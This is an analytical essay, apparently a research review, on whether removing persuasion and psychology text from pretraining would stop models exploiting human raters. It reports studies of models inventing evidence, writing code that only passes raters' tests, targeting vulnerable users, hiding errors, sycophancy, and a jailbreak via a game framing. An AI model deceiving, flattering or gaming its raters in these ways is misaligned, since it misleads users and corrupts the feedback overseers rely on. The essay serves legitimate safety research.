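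The model may also have had little else to improve. Wen and colleagues list its training input as the question and the answer options, without the passage. The list may be abbreviated, since they also describe the model taking quotations from the passage. If the model could not read the passage, it had to guess the answer and invent the evidence, because it had no option to say it did not know. Under those unusual conditions, training could raise its score mainly by making the invented evidence more believable.

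In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. On a subset of 160 questions, evaluators approved more wrong answers than before training, but the increase was much smaller than with the original rewards. In the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. These models had the same pretraining as the misleading ones, so they started with the same knowledge of people, but they used it far less when trained with a different reward.

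### Programs that pass the tests people write

An automated grader, not people, rated programs during feedback training in the programming task. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. Their evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The grader's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

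The trained model's wrong programs then fooled people. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training it could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One program completely convinced its evaluator after passing four tests, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

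Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that people's tests resemble the two simple tests used as the reward, so a program that passes one set will often pass the other. The code may have become harder to read because the reward gave no credit for readability. If this explanation is right, the exploit required knowledge of programming but not of people, and a filter would have had to remove Python from the training data to prevent it.

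Researchers had earlier built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed code. It worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such code, but a similar detector did little better than chance on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. This would be expected if their model does not represent its programs as deceptive, though a failed detector is only weak evidence of that.

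Exploits of automated graders are older than chatbots, and many would not fool a person. Wen and colleagues list several. In 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In 2017, a model wrote barely readable summaries that scored highly on a formula that counts overlapping words. In 2023, researchers found that a model trained with a reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer and worse answers. The last case is closer to rater exploitation, because the upvotes came from people who may have favoured length.

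Removing knowledge of psychology from the training text would help less when a program does the grading, because human psychology matters less there. But the programming task shows that an exploit of an automated grader can also work on people if the grader copies their shortcuts. A developer who replaced raters with a program modelled on them would still have the problem, and removing psychology from the training text would not help.

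### Picking out the users who can be swayed

Of the documented exploits, the one most likely to have needed a model of humans comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training, to earn approval from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, updated the chatbot, and repeated the process.

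They tried four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
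- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users hard to sway. Each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of those who rewarded harmful encouragement suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

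The chatbot could learn which users to target by finding a pattern that went with high ratings, without using knowledge of human weakness. Williams and colleagues worried that it was using such knowledge, since it singled out people described as gullible, so they replaced the description with an arbitrary sign. Users who could be swayed now liked red, and the others liked blue. The chatbot still learned whom to target, and learned it faster than with the original profiles, although it could not have learned from a psychology textbook that people who like red are easily led.

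Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the chatbot more careful, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, some knowledge of human weakness was protecting users, and filtering it out could have put them at greater risk.

Two other versions gave the chatbot less information about which users could be swayed. In one, there was no profile and the users' messages gave few clues. The chatbot struggled to distinguish the two kinds of user from a single message, but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns. In the other, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so only their later replies could distinguish them. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and in 20% of those with the rest. To do this, it had to react to a person's replies, which is closer to ordinary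 social skill than reacting to colours is.

Some evidence suggests that the models did more than follow patterns. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it often described manipulating or deceiving users, usually saying this was for the users' own good. But their instructions pushed it very hard to explain its motives, and written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer.

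The booking service raises a different issue, because the chatbot gained by controlling what users could see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may sometimes do best by restricting what that person observes. One reason is that a person might make more mistakes with complete information than with less. An assistant in their model has to account for how the person decides, but much of its incentive to restrict information comes from the two seeing different things. If users rate bad news lower and can't see an error message, hiding the error earns the chatbot better ratings, and it can discover this while knowing very little about them.

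Williams and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o-mini as an automated judge to remove bad conversations during training. For the booking service, they told the judge that users could not see the tool's responses and that hiding errors was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming false success but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at recognising this. Talking users out of a booking takes more social skill than claiming false success did, since the chatbot needs a reason that suits the trip, but such reasons are common on travel forums.

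The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. However, no real people took part, which limits the findings. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model that was being trained, so the chatbot was learning to please a copy of itself. This may have been easier than learning to please other users.

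Most raters are also harder to target because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the paid worker who will score its answer. It can therefore only use tactics that work on raters in general. Workers who hold the conversation themselves are an exception, because their messages reveal something about them.

### Agreeing with the user

Agreement is probably the simplest such tactic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them gave in to users in several ways. They praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned correct answers when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

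To see whether ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model fitted to these labels predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time on pairs not used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Under the selection formula, even a much smaller preference can become a fixed habit when the drift penalty is weak.

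"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The preference model (a reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

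These agreeable answers were probably more convincing than ordinary sycophancy, because the researchers had instructed a model to write them and then used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowd workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, so flattery gave them no personal reason to approve. They also had no internet access, so they must have approved the false answers mostly because they could not tell the answers were false.

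Feedback training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more inclined to tailor its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before this training began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and imitation of example answers probably contributed to it. A filter could directly reduce only the part that came from pretraining.

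In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the base model through each available later stage, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model that had been through later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up answers they held firmly as often as answers they held loosely.

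The base model may therefore have the knowledge needed for this kind of sycophancy, but it does not show the behaviour until later training brings it out. However, base models continue text rather than hold conversations, so the format may account for part of the difference. Later training also includes imitation of example answers as well as ratings, so the ratings may not be solely responsible.

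Sycophancy may also vary in how it works inside a model. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the text of the answers identified the kind correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the kinds were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, since each kind responded most strongly to different inputs. But if the kinds are distinct, removing one body of text might weaken one of them without affecting the others.

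Much of this research measures what models do but not whether anyone is deceived. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and noted that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it. A model that gives in to a user may not have exploited a rater, because a rater might notice and lower its score.

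Agreeing with someone takes little knowledge, since a model only has to recognise what the user thinks and produce something that fits. Forums, letters, reviews and novels are full of people doing this. A filter could remove guides to flattery and still leave these examples in the training data.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The same problem reached the public with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

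OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the increase in sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

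OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic update. Most of the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI had therefore relied on user approval twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked, and was misled both times.

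It is hard to tell from this case which knowledge the model used, because OpenAI has not published the reward signals, the data or the size of the effect. But comparing the two versions helps. OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of training on top of a pretrained model, and the version it restored was more balanced. The update also included fresher data, so the two versions may not have known exactly the same things. Even so, GPT-4o most likely knew how to flatter people before the spring 2025 update, and the new rewards made it do so more often.

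In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Sorting the exploits by the knowledge they needed

The table sorts each exploit by the minimum knowledge needed to find it. A model may have used more, and pretraining on text about persuasion may have helped it find the exploit sooner. The sorting is an inference except in two cases. The robot hand's network had no text to learn from, and Williams and colleagues directly tested whether their chatbot needed to know that its targets were gullible.

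Only one exploit seems to use specific knowledge of human weaknesses, and the chatbot didn't need that knowledge when it had another sign to go by. This counts against the proposal, but the sample is small and probably skewed. The language models whose training researchers could examine most closely had seven or eight billion parameters, and a more capable model might find exploits that depend on a subtler understanding of psychology. Researchers would also find these exploits the hardest to notice, because they share the weaknesses being exploited.

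| Knowledge needed | Exploit | Could a filter for persuasion and manipulation have removed it? | Basis for the sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Robot hand blocks the camera's view | No, the network had read no text | Follows from the setup |
| Trial and error, with programming skill | Wrong programs pass simple tests (Wen and colleagues) | No, the skill comes from code | Inferred; the training reward was automated |
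| Trial and error | Chatbot targets users by favourite colour (Williams and colleagues) | No, the sign was arbitrary | Tested |
| Ordinary social skill | Wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments (Wen and colleagues) | Unlikely, since essays and journalism teach the same skill | Inferred |
| Ordinary social skill | Chatbot hides a booking error or talks the user out of booking (Williams and colleagues) | Unlikely | Inferred |
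| Ordinary social skill | Chatbot tells users apart by their replies (Williams and colleagues) | Unlikely, since any conversation calls for this | Inferred |
| Ordinary social skill | Model agrees with the user's mistakes (Sharma and colleagues) or flatters the user (GPT-4o) | Unlikely, though it might make the habit rarer at the start | Inferred |
| Specific knowledge of human weaknesses | Chatbot targets users described as gullible (Williams and colleagues) | Perhaps, but the chatbot could use other signs | Partly tested, by replacing the description with a colour |

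## Which knowledge would have to go, and where it sits in the training text

Filtering out knowledge of persuasion and manipulation requires deciding which text to remove. Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, gives an unusually explicit answer in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. The essay is undated but probably from late 2025, since it cites a 2025 US law and refers to tests that Anthropic described "over the summer".

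### A ban on behavioural economics and neuroscience

Skladany wants lawmakers to create "datarails", which would restrict what developers put into training data, as guardrails restrict what a model puts out. He would ban behavioural economics research from training data. He names eight of the effects it studies, including framing (the wording of a choice changes what people choose), anchoring (the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it) and loss aversion (people mind losing £10 more than they enjoy gaining £10). He would also ban neuroscience research, from how brain regions interact to how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Child development research could also be banned, to stop AI companies from manipulating children.

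Skladany's main reason is that guardrails are hard to get right. A hacker claimed to have got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game in which its safeguards did not apply. Developers cannot foresee every such trick, and Skladany thinks it is simpler to check the training data beforehand. He also worries about harm that no single output reveals, such as a chatbot that slips occasional falsehoods into mostly accurate answers.

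He would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialised educational tools with no connection to the internet or to other AI programs. Governments could enforce the ban by making developers document what they left out and hand over a random sample of their training data. They could also try to trick models into revealing banned content, and pay hackers who succeed. Such tests would show whether a model can explain loss aversion, but not whether it can write a wrong answer that a hurried rater accepts.

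Skladany wants to protect consumers and voters and never mentions raters, and his list of eight effects fits raters poorly. Someone choosing between subscription plans may well fall for anchoring or framing, but a rater comparing two answers about tenancy law mostly has trouble telling which one is right. The documented exploits relied on agreement, invented evidence and code that passed simple tests, none of which the eight effects describe. Research on time pressure comes closest, since raters often work under time limits.

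He concedes that AI might uncover the same weaknesses by studying how people communicate, but he treats this as a future possibility that doesn't excuse doing nothing now. Judging by the documented exploits, though, AI may already usually learn these weaknesses from ordinary communication and feedback.

### Five kinds of text

The research that Skladany would ban is only one kind of text that could help a model win undeserved ratings. The table divides such text into five kinds. Its entries are judgements based on how people write each kind and on the exploits documented so far.

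| Kind of text | Examples | How easily a classifier could find it | How directly it serves rater exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals of manipulation | Guides to high-pressure selling, seduction, propaganda or phishing | Fairly easily | Weakly, since most concern live contact with a target |
| Research on bias and persuasion | Papers and textbooks on anchoring, framing or attitude change | Easily | Weakly, since it supplies facts more than writing skill |
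| Material on raters | Rating guidelines, papers on raters' errors, raters' posts about their work | Easily in papers, less easily in forums | Very directly, though ratings convey much of the same information |
| Text that persuades without describing persuasion | Advertising, editorials, debates, fiction, sales talk | Poorly, apart from advertising | Directly, since it teaches the skill |
| Traces of approval | Upvotes, likes, accepted answers, reviews | Easily for vote counts, poorly for approval in words | Directly, since they show which answers people like |

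Manuals of manipulation are usually explicit about their purpose, so a classifier can identify them by their vocabulary. It will mainly have trouble with text that describes the same tricks to warn people, such as a bank's page on telephone fraud, which may contain most of a fraudster's script. Much of what the manuals teach, such as how to build a false friendship, would be useless against a rater, who has two minutes and never replies.

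Research on bias and persuasion has its own journals and technical terms, so most of it should be easy to find. But its findings also turn up in marketing blogs, self-help books and newspaper columns, often without the technical terms. A filter that removed only the papers would leave the popular versions.

Material on raters is the most directly useful for exploiting them. A model could learn from Hosking and colleagues' paper, for example, which tone hides errors best. Rating guidelines describe what raters look for, and posts by raters may describe what they skip. This is probably a small body of text with distinctive terms such as "annotator agreement", so an experiment that removed it would take little work. The gain might be small too, because the reward model already gives higher scores to whatever raters favour. Guidelines also describe good answers, so a model trained without them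 could be slower to learn how to earn high ratings honestly.

Text that persuades without describing persuasion is much harder to pick out. In the landlord example, a solicitor's letter could teach a model how to make "two years" sound authoritative without ever mentioning persuasion. Researchers have labelled examples that could help train a classifier. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) drew on news in which annotators had marked propaganda techniques phrase by phrase, conversations in which one person tried to get another to give to charity, and text scored for clickbait. Filtering is difficult when one sentence of an honest article uses a propaganda technique, because a developer must either discard the article or cut the sentence and train on the rest.

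A different problem with word lists is that they can match sound arguments as well as misleading ones. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasion, used a language model to generate lists for each of its categories in seven varieties of language, which people then reviewed. Some lists consisted of "hard negatives", which resemble the target but should not count. The instructions for formal phrases gave "in conclusion", "on the grounds that" and "it follows that" as examples of what to collect. These phrases may be useful signs that someone is arguing a case, but a filter that relied on them would remove both kinds of argument.

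Signs of approval in the training text can teach a model what people like, much as ratings do. A forum page may show a question, several answers and the number of votes for each, and a model that learns to predict the votes is learning to do nearly what a reward model does. The poor results from the reward model based on Stack Exchange upvotes suggest that some of what it learns would be the voters' errors. Simple rules can delete the vote counts, but not replies such as "Thanks, this is exactly what I needed", or the influence of popularity on the order of the answers.

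### How much of the web is persuasive

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how widespread such text is. A register is a kind of text that belongs to a particular situation, such as a recipe, a news report or an advertisement. The paper estimates the number of tokens in each of nine main registers, using a very large collection of English web pages sorted by an automatic classifier.

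| Register | Tokens (billions) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Wikis and information sites | 695 | 24% |
| News and blogs | 545 | 19% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 421 | 15% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 416 | 15% |
| Discussion forums | 314 | 11% |
| Machine-translated text | 306 | 11% |
| Recipes and instructions | 100 | 4% |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 | 1% |
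| Song lyrics and poems | 20 | 1% |

The shares are rough because they come from adding up the nine figures, and the classifier could give a page several labels or none. Even so, advertising and opinion, the two most openly persuasive registers, make up about 29% of the total. Many of the web's reviews and votes would be in the opinion and forum registers.

Myntti and colleagues also trained a separate small model on each register and tested the models on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on advertisements and commercial sites was among the weakest, but the one trained on opinion was the fourth best, ahead of those trained on news or on information sites generally. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and description also improved results. A developer could therefore probably drop advertising with little effect on such benchmarks, while dropping opinion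 would lower scores. These scores are weak evidence of how well a model writes for people.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. The topic is what a page is about, and the format, such as academic writing or a tutorial, covers its style, intent and venue. Topic and format were almost unrelated, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means that knowing a page's topic doesn't help you predict its format and 1 means that you can predict it exactly.

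The research that Skladany would ban is defined mostly by topic, whereas persuasive writing is a format and can be about anything. A filter that removed every page about psychology would leave the persuasive pages about cars, diets and tenancy law. Automatically grouping similar pages would not easily find them either. When Wettig and colleagues used an algorithm to sort pages into 24 groups without predefined categories, the groups matched topic (0.46 on the same scale) far more closely than format (0.13).

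Wettig and colleagues' method suggests how a developer could build a filter for persuasive writing. They defined their categories and had a large language model label 80,000 pages. They then trained a small model to reproduce those labels, after first training it on a million labels from a weaker model, and used it to label the whole collection. A developer could do the same with a definition of manipulative writing, but the filter would inherit the large model's mistakes. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections and discussion forums into one category because the language model had trouble telling them apart. Telling a manipulative argument from a fair one is surely harder, and people often disagree about it too.

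Developers' existing quality filters may be raising the share of some of the five kinds of text. One popular filter, FineWeb-Edu, keeps pages of educational value. Wettig and colleagues found that it selects a mix of pages similar to the one that does best on a widely used knowledge test. That mix gives extra weight to academic writing, which includes research on bias, and to question-and-answer forums, which are full of votes.

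Neither study measures persuasion directly. An advertisement for a bus timetable may hardly persuade at all, and an encyclopedia article can persuade very effectively. The token counts show where openly persuasive writing is concentrated, but not how much each kind of text contributes to a model's skill at persuasion.

### Facts against psychological tactics

How much a filter could achieve also depends on which skills make a model persuasive. Removing text about psychology might weaken a model that persuades mainly by exploiting biases. But if the model persuades mainly by supplying many relevant claims, the filter would leave nearly all of its source material in place.

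*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough comparison of factual argument and psychological tactics. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The model moved opinion by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, more than with any other instruction. Two psychological tactics did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case.

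Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points of opinion change on average. The number of checkable claims mattered much more. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points, and the density of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions and 75% among models that had been through a developer's own later training.

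One part of the study resembles feedback training. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. For openly available models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points. It also raised the average number of claims by 1.15 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Selecting for predicted belief change was enough to cause both of these changes, without instructions to make more claims or less accurate ones.

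Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released as a preprint in June 2026 under the title *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

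The researchers then restricted the models to roughly human length and speed. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' 4.1-point advantage over debaters the researchers had since coached disappeared. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction did not isolate the number of claims, because people also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but the perceived strength of the arguments fell by nearly twice as much. Confident wording does not explain the advantage. The models used fewer intensifying words than people did, though they also hedged less.

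Coaching provides a little evidence on the other side. After the debaters studied what the AI would have said in their place, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Extra claims may help only in much larger numbers, or something besides the number of claims may matter.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did not reproduce the advantage of facts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They gave models the same information instruction in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The information instruction made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive. GPT-5 changed the stance of 20.4% of people with the plain instruction and 11.0% with the information instruction, after subtracting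 the change in a comparison group.

They also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the user contact a representative, had the strongest positive association with opinion change. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no association, while hedging and openly challenging the user were associated with smaller shifts. These correlations may not show what causes opinion change, since a model may suggest action when the user already seems to be changing their mind. If they do reflect what persuades people, the useful tactics are still familiar ones. Calls to action, for example, are common in campaign leaflets, which would stay in the training data even if neuroscience were removed.

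Psychological tactics may matter more when the aim is to change what people do. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After talking with a model instructed to explain what donations achieve, they gave 21.3 pence more than a comparison group, while professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence. Participants rated the model higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including arousing emotion and building commitment in steps. But the researchers warn that people who feel convinced may rate everything highly.

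A rater has to judge whether an answer is right, while most of the political opinions in these studies have no correct answer. The most relevant finding for raters is therefore that people could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A rater with a search engine and enough time would do better, but each claim needs a separate check, so a dense answer uses up that time. The invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading task affected evaluators in much the same way.

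When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the models' average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help a developer, because raters give their scores immediately.

If a model's persuasiveness depends on the number of claims it makes, removing psychology would reduce its persuasive skill less than Skladany expects. But none of these experiments removed any knowledge. Every model had learned about people from its training text and may have used this to choose which facts to mention to whom, even when told only to inform. A poor result for moral reframing shows that telling a model to use that tactic does not help, but a model with no knowledge of moral psychology might still be less persuasive.

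### Whether persuasive writing teaches persuasion

If models learn persuasion from persuasive writing, training on more of it should make them more persuasive. The evidence is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a model for about ten passes on claims paired with arguments raised its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, which the paper describes as moderate. These pairs are plain examples of persuasive writing and don't need to explain how persuasion works. A further stage of training on preferences between answers had no measurable additional effect.

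In contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations, the models did not become significantly more persuasive. They may already have learned how to argue during pretraining. Both results come from adding text to a model already trained on a great deal of persuasive writing. Removing all of that writing before pretraining could have a much larger effect.

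Even a model with little skill at persuasion might learn it from feedback. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with three billion parameters on claims and arguments from sources such as debate.org and r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The model was rewarded when it moved a second model, the listener, towards its side. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and also became more persuasive to listeners it had not trained with. All the listeners were language models, although 45 people who reviewed 149 conversations found that the main listener changed its mind in mostly reasonable ways. The small model had also had ordinary pretraining, so we can't tell from this experiment how quickly a filtered model would learn to persuade as well.

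Cheng and You build on a theory called Bayesian persuasion, which assumes a listener who has no biases, knows how the persuader chooses what to reveal, and updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this listener can end up approving wrong answers, which is a problem for any plan to remove psychology from the training text.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right and that a rater approves an answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. If the model gives no supporting evidence, every answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the rater approves none of them. If it reveals everything it knows, the rater approves only the right answers, 30% of the total. Now suppose that the model cites a convincing source for every right answer and for a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones. When the rater sees a source, the chance that the answer is right is

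$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{source}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q}.$$

This stays at 50% or more as long as $q$ is no greater than 3/7. When $q$ is 3/7, the model cites a source for all of the right answers, which are 30% of the total, and for wrong answers that make up another 30%. The rater reasons correctly but still approves 60% of answers, half of which are wrong.

Real raters don't know how often a model supports wrong answers, and they reason less well than the rater in the example, so they should be easier to mislead. But the example shows that some exploitation comes from what raters cannot see, as with OpenAI's robot hand, and filtering out text about cognitive biases would not prevent it.

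### What a filter would catch and what it would leave

An example shows how differently a filter would perform on explicit material and on persuasive writing in general. It assumes a training set of a trillion tokens and a filter that catches 95% of its target and wrongly removes 1% of everything else. It also assumes that manuals, research and material on raters together make up 0.1% of the tokens, and that persuasive writing makes up 10%. The last row replaces the 10% with the combined share of advertising and opinion in the data from Myntti and colleagues.

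| Target | Share of tokens | Target tokens removed | Target tokens left | Other tokens removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit material | 0.1% | 0.95 billion | 0.05 billion | 10 billion |
| Persuasive writing | 10% | 95 billion | 5 billion | 9 billion |
| Advertising and opinion | 29% | 279 billion | 15 billion | 7 billion |

For explicit material, the filter wrongly removes about ten tokens for every one it was meant to catch. That is only 1% of the training set, which a developer might accept. It also misses 50 million tokens, equivalent to 500 books on manipulation, bias and raters, at about 100,000 tokens per book.

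The filter would tend to miss the material that looks least like its target, such as a manipulative relationship in a novel or a sales trick in a forum anecdote. Most of what it removed by mistake would be on closely related subjects, such as fraud warnings and advice on negotiation.

A second classifier could help by checking everything the first one flagged. If it had the same accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, the innocent tokens removed would fall from 10 billion to 0.1 billion, while the explicit material left behind would rise from 50 million tokens to just under 100 million. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a fraud warning that confuses one classifier is likely to confuse the other.

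Accuracy helps much less when the filter targets persuasive writing. If we assume that such writing makes up 10% of the training set, the 5 billion tokens the filter missed would fill 50,000 books, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. A perfect filter would miss none, but it would delete a tenth of the training set, including honest reviews, sermons, campaign speeches and most of the essays from which a model could learn to argue well.

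## How filtering has worked for hazardous science

The best evidence that filtering can remove an ability comes from subjects other than persuasion. Researchers have removed text about dangerous biology, weapons and medicine from pretraining data, trained models on the rest and measured what those models no longer knew. The filters mostly worked, but they relied on features of scientific knowledge that knowledge of persuasion largely lacks.

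### How the filters find the text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe such a filter in the most detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. People can easily remove safeguards added after pretraining, so the researchers tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous facts would be harder to misuse.

Their target was biology that could help someone make a weapon. As a harmless stand-in, they used 24,453 scientific papers on related topics, which the makers of an earlier test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) had collected. The filter has two stages:

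1. A word list flags suspicious documents. To build it, Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, went through about 15,000 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. It then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the target papers rather than in general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and a simple text search flags any document that contains two or more of them.
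2. A classifier, which is itself a small language model, reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training set. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. These included target papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, since dangerous facts do not appear only in journals.

About 92% of the pretraining documents pass the word list and never reach the classifier, which reduces the computing needed. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

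In testing, the word list caught 98% of the target documents. But when the test set included ordinary web pages, 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament the pandemic cut short.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had language models write some by answering harmless and dangerous science questions. Of the six methods they compared for telling the two kinds apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller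 model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on all of the pretraining data, so the researchers tried the small model alone and the small model combined with Sonnet. The small model worked well alone, but the combination slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons test, even though it included the classifier that had done best in testing. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. A filter for manipulation could easily have the same problem, and its developers might not notice until they had pretrained a model.

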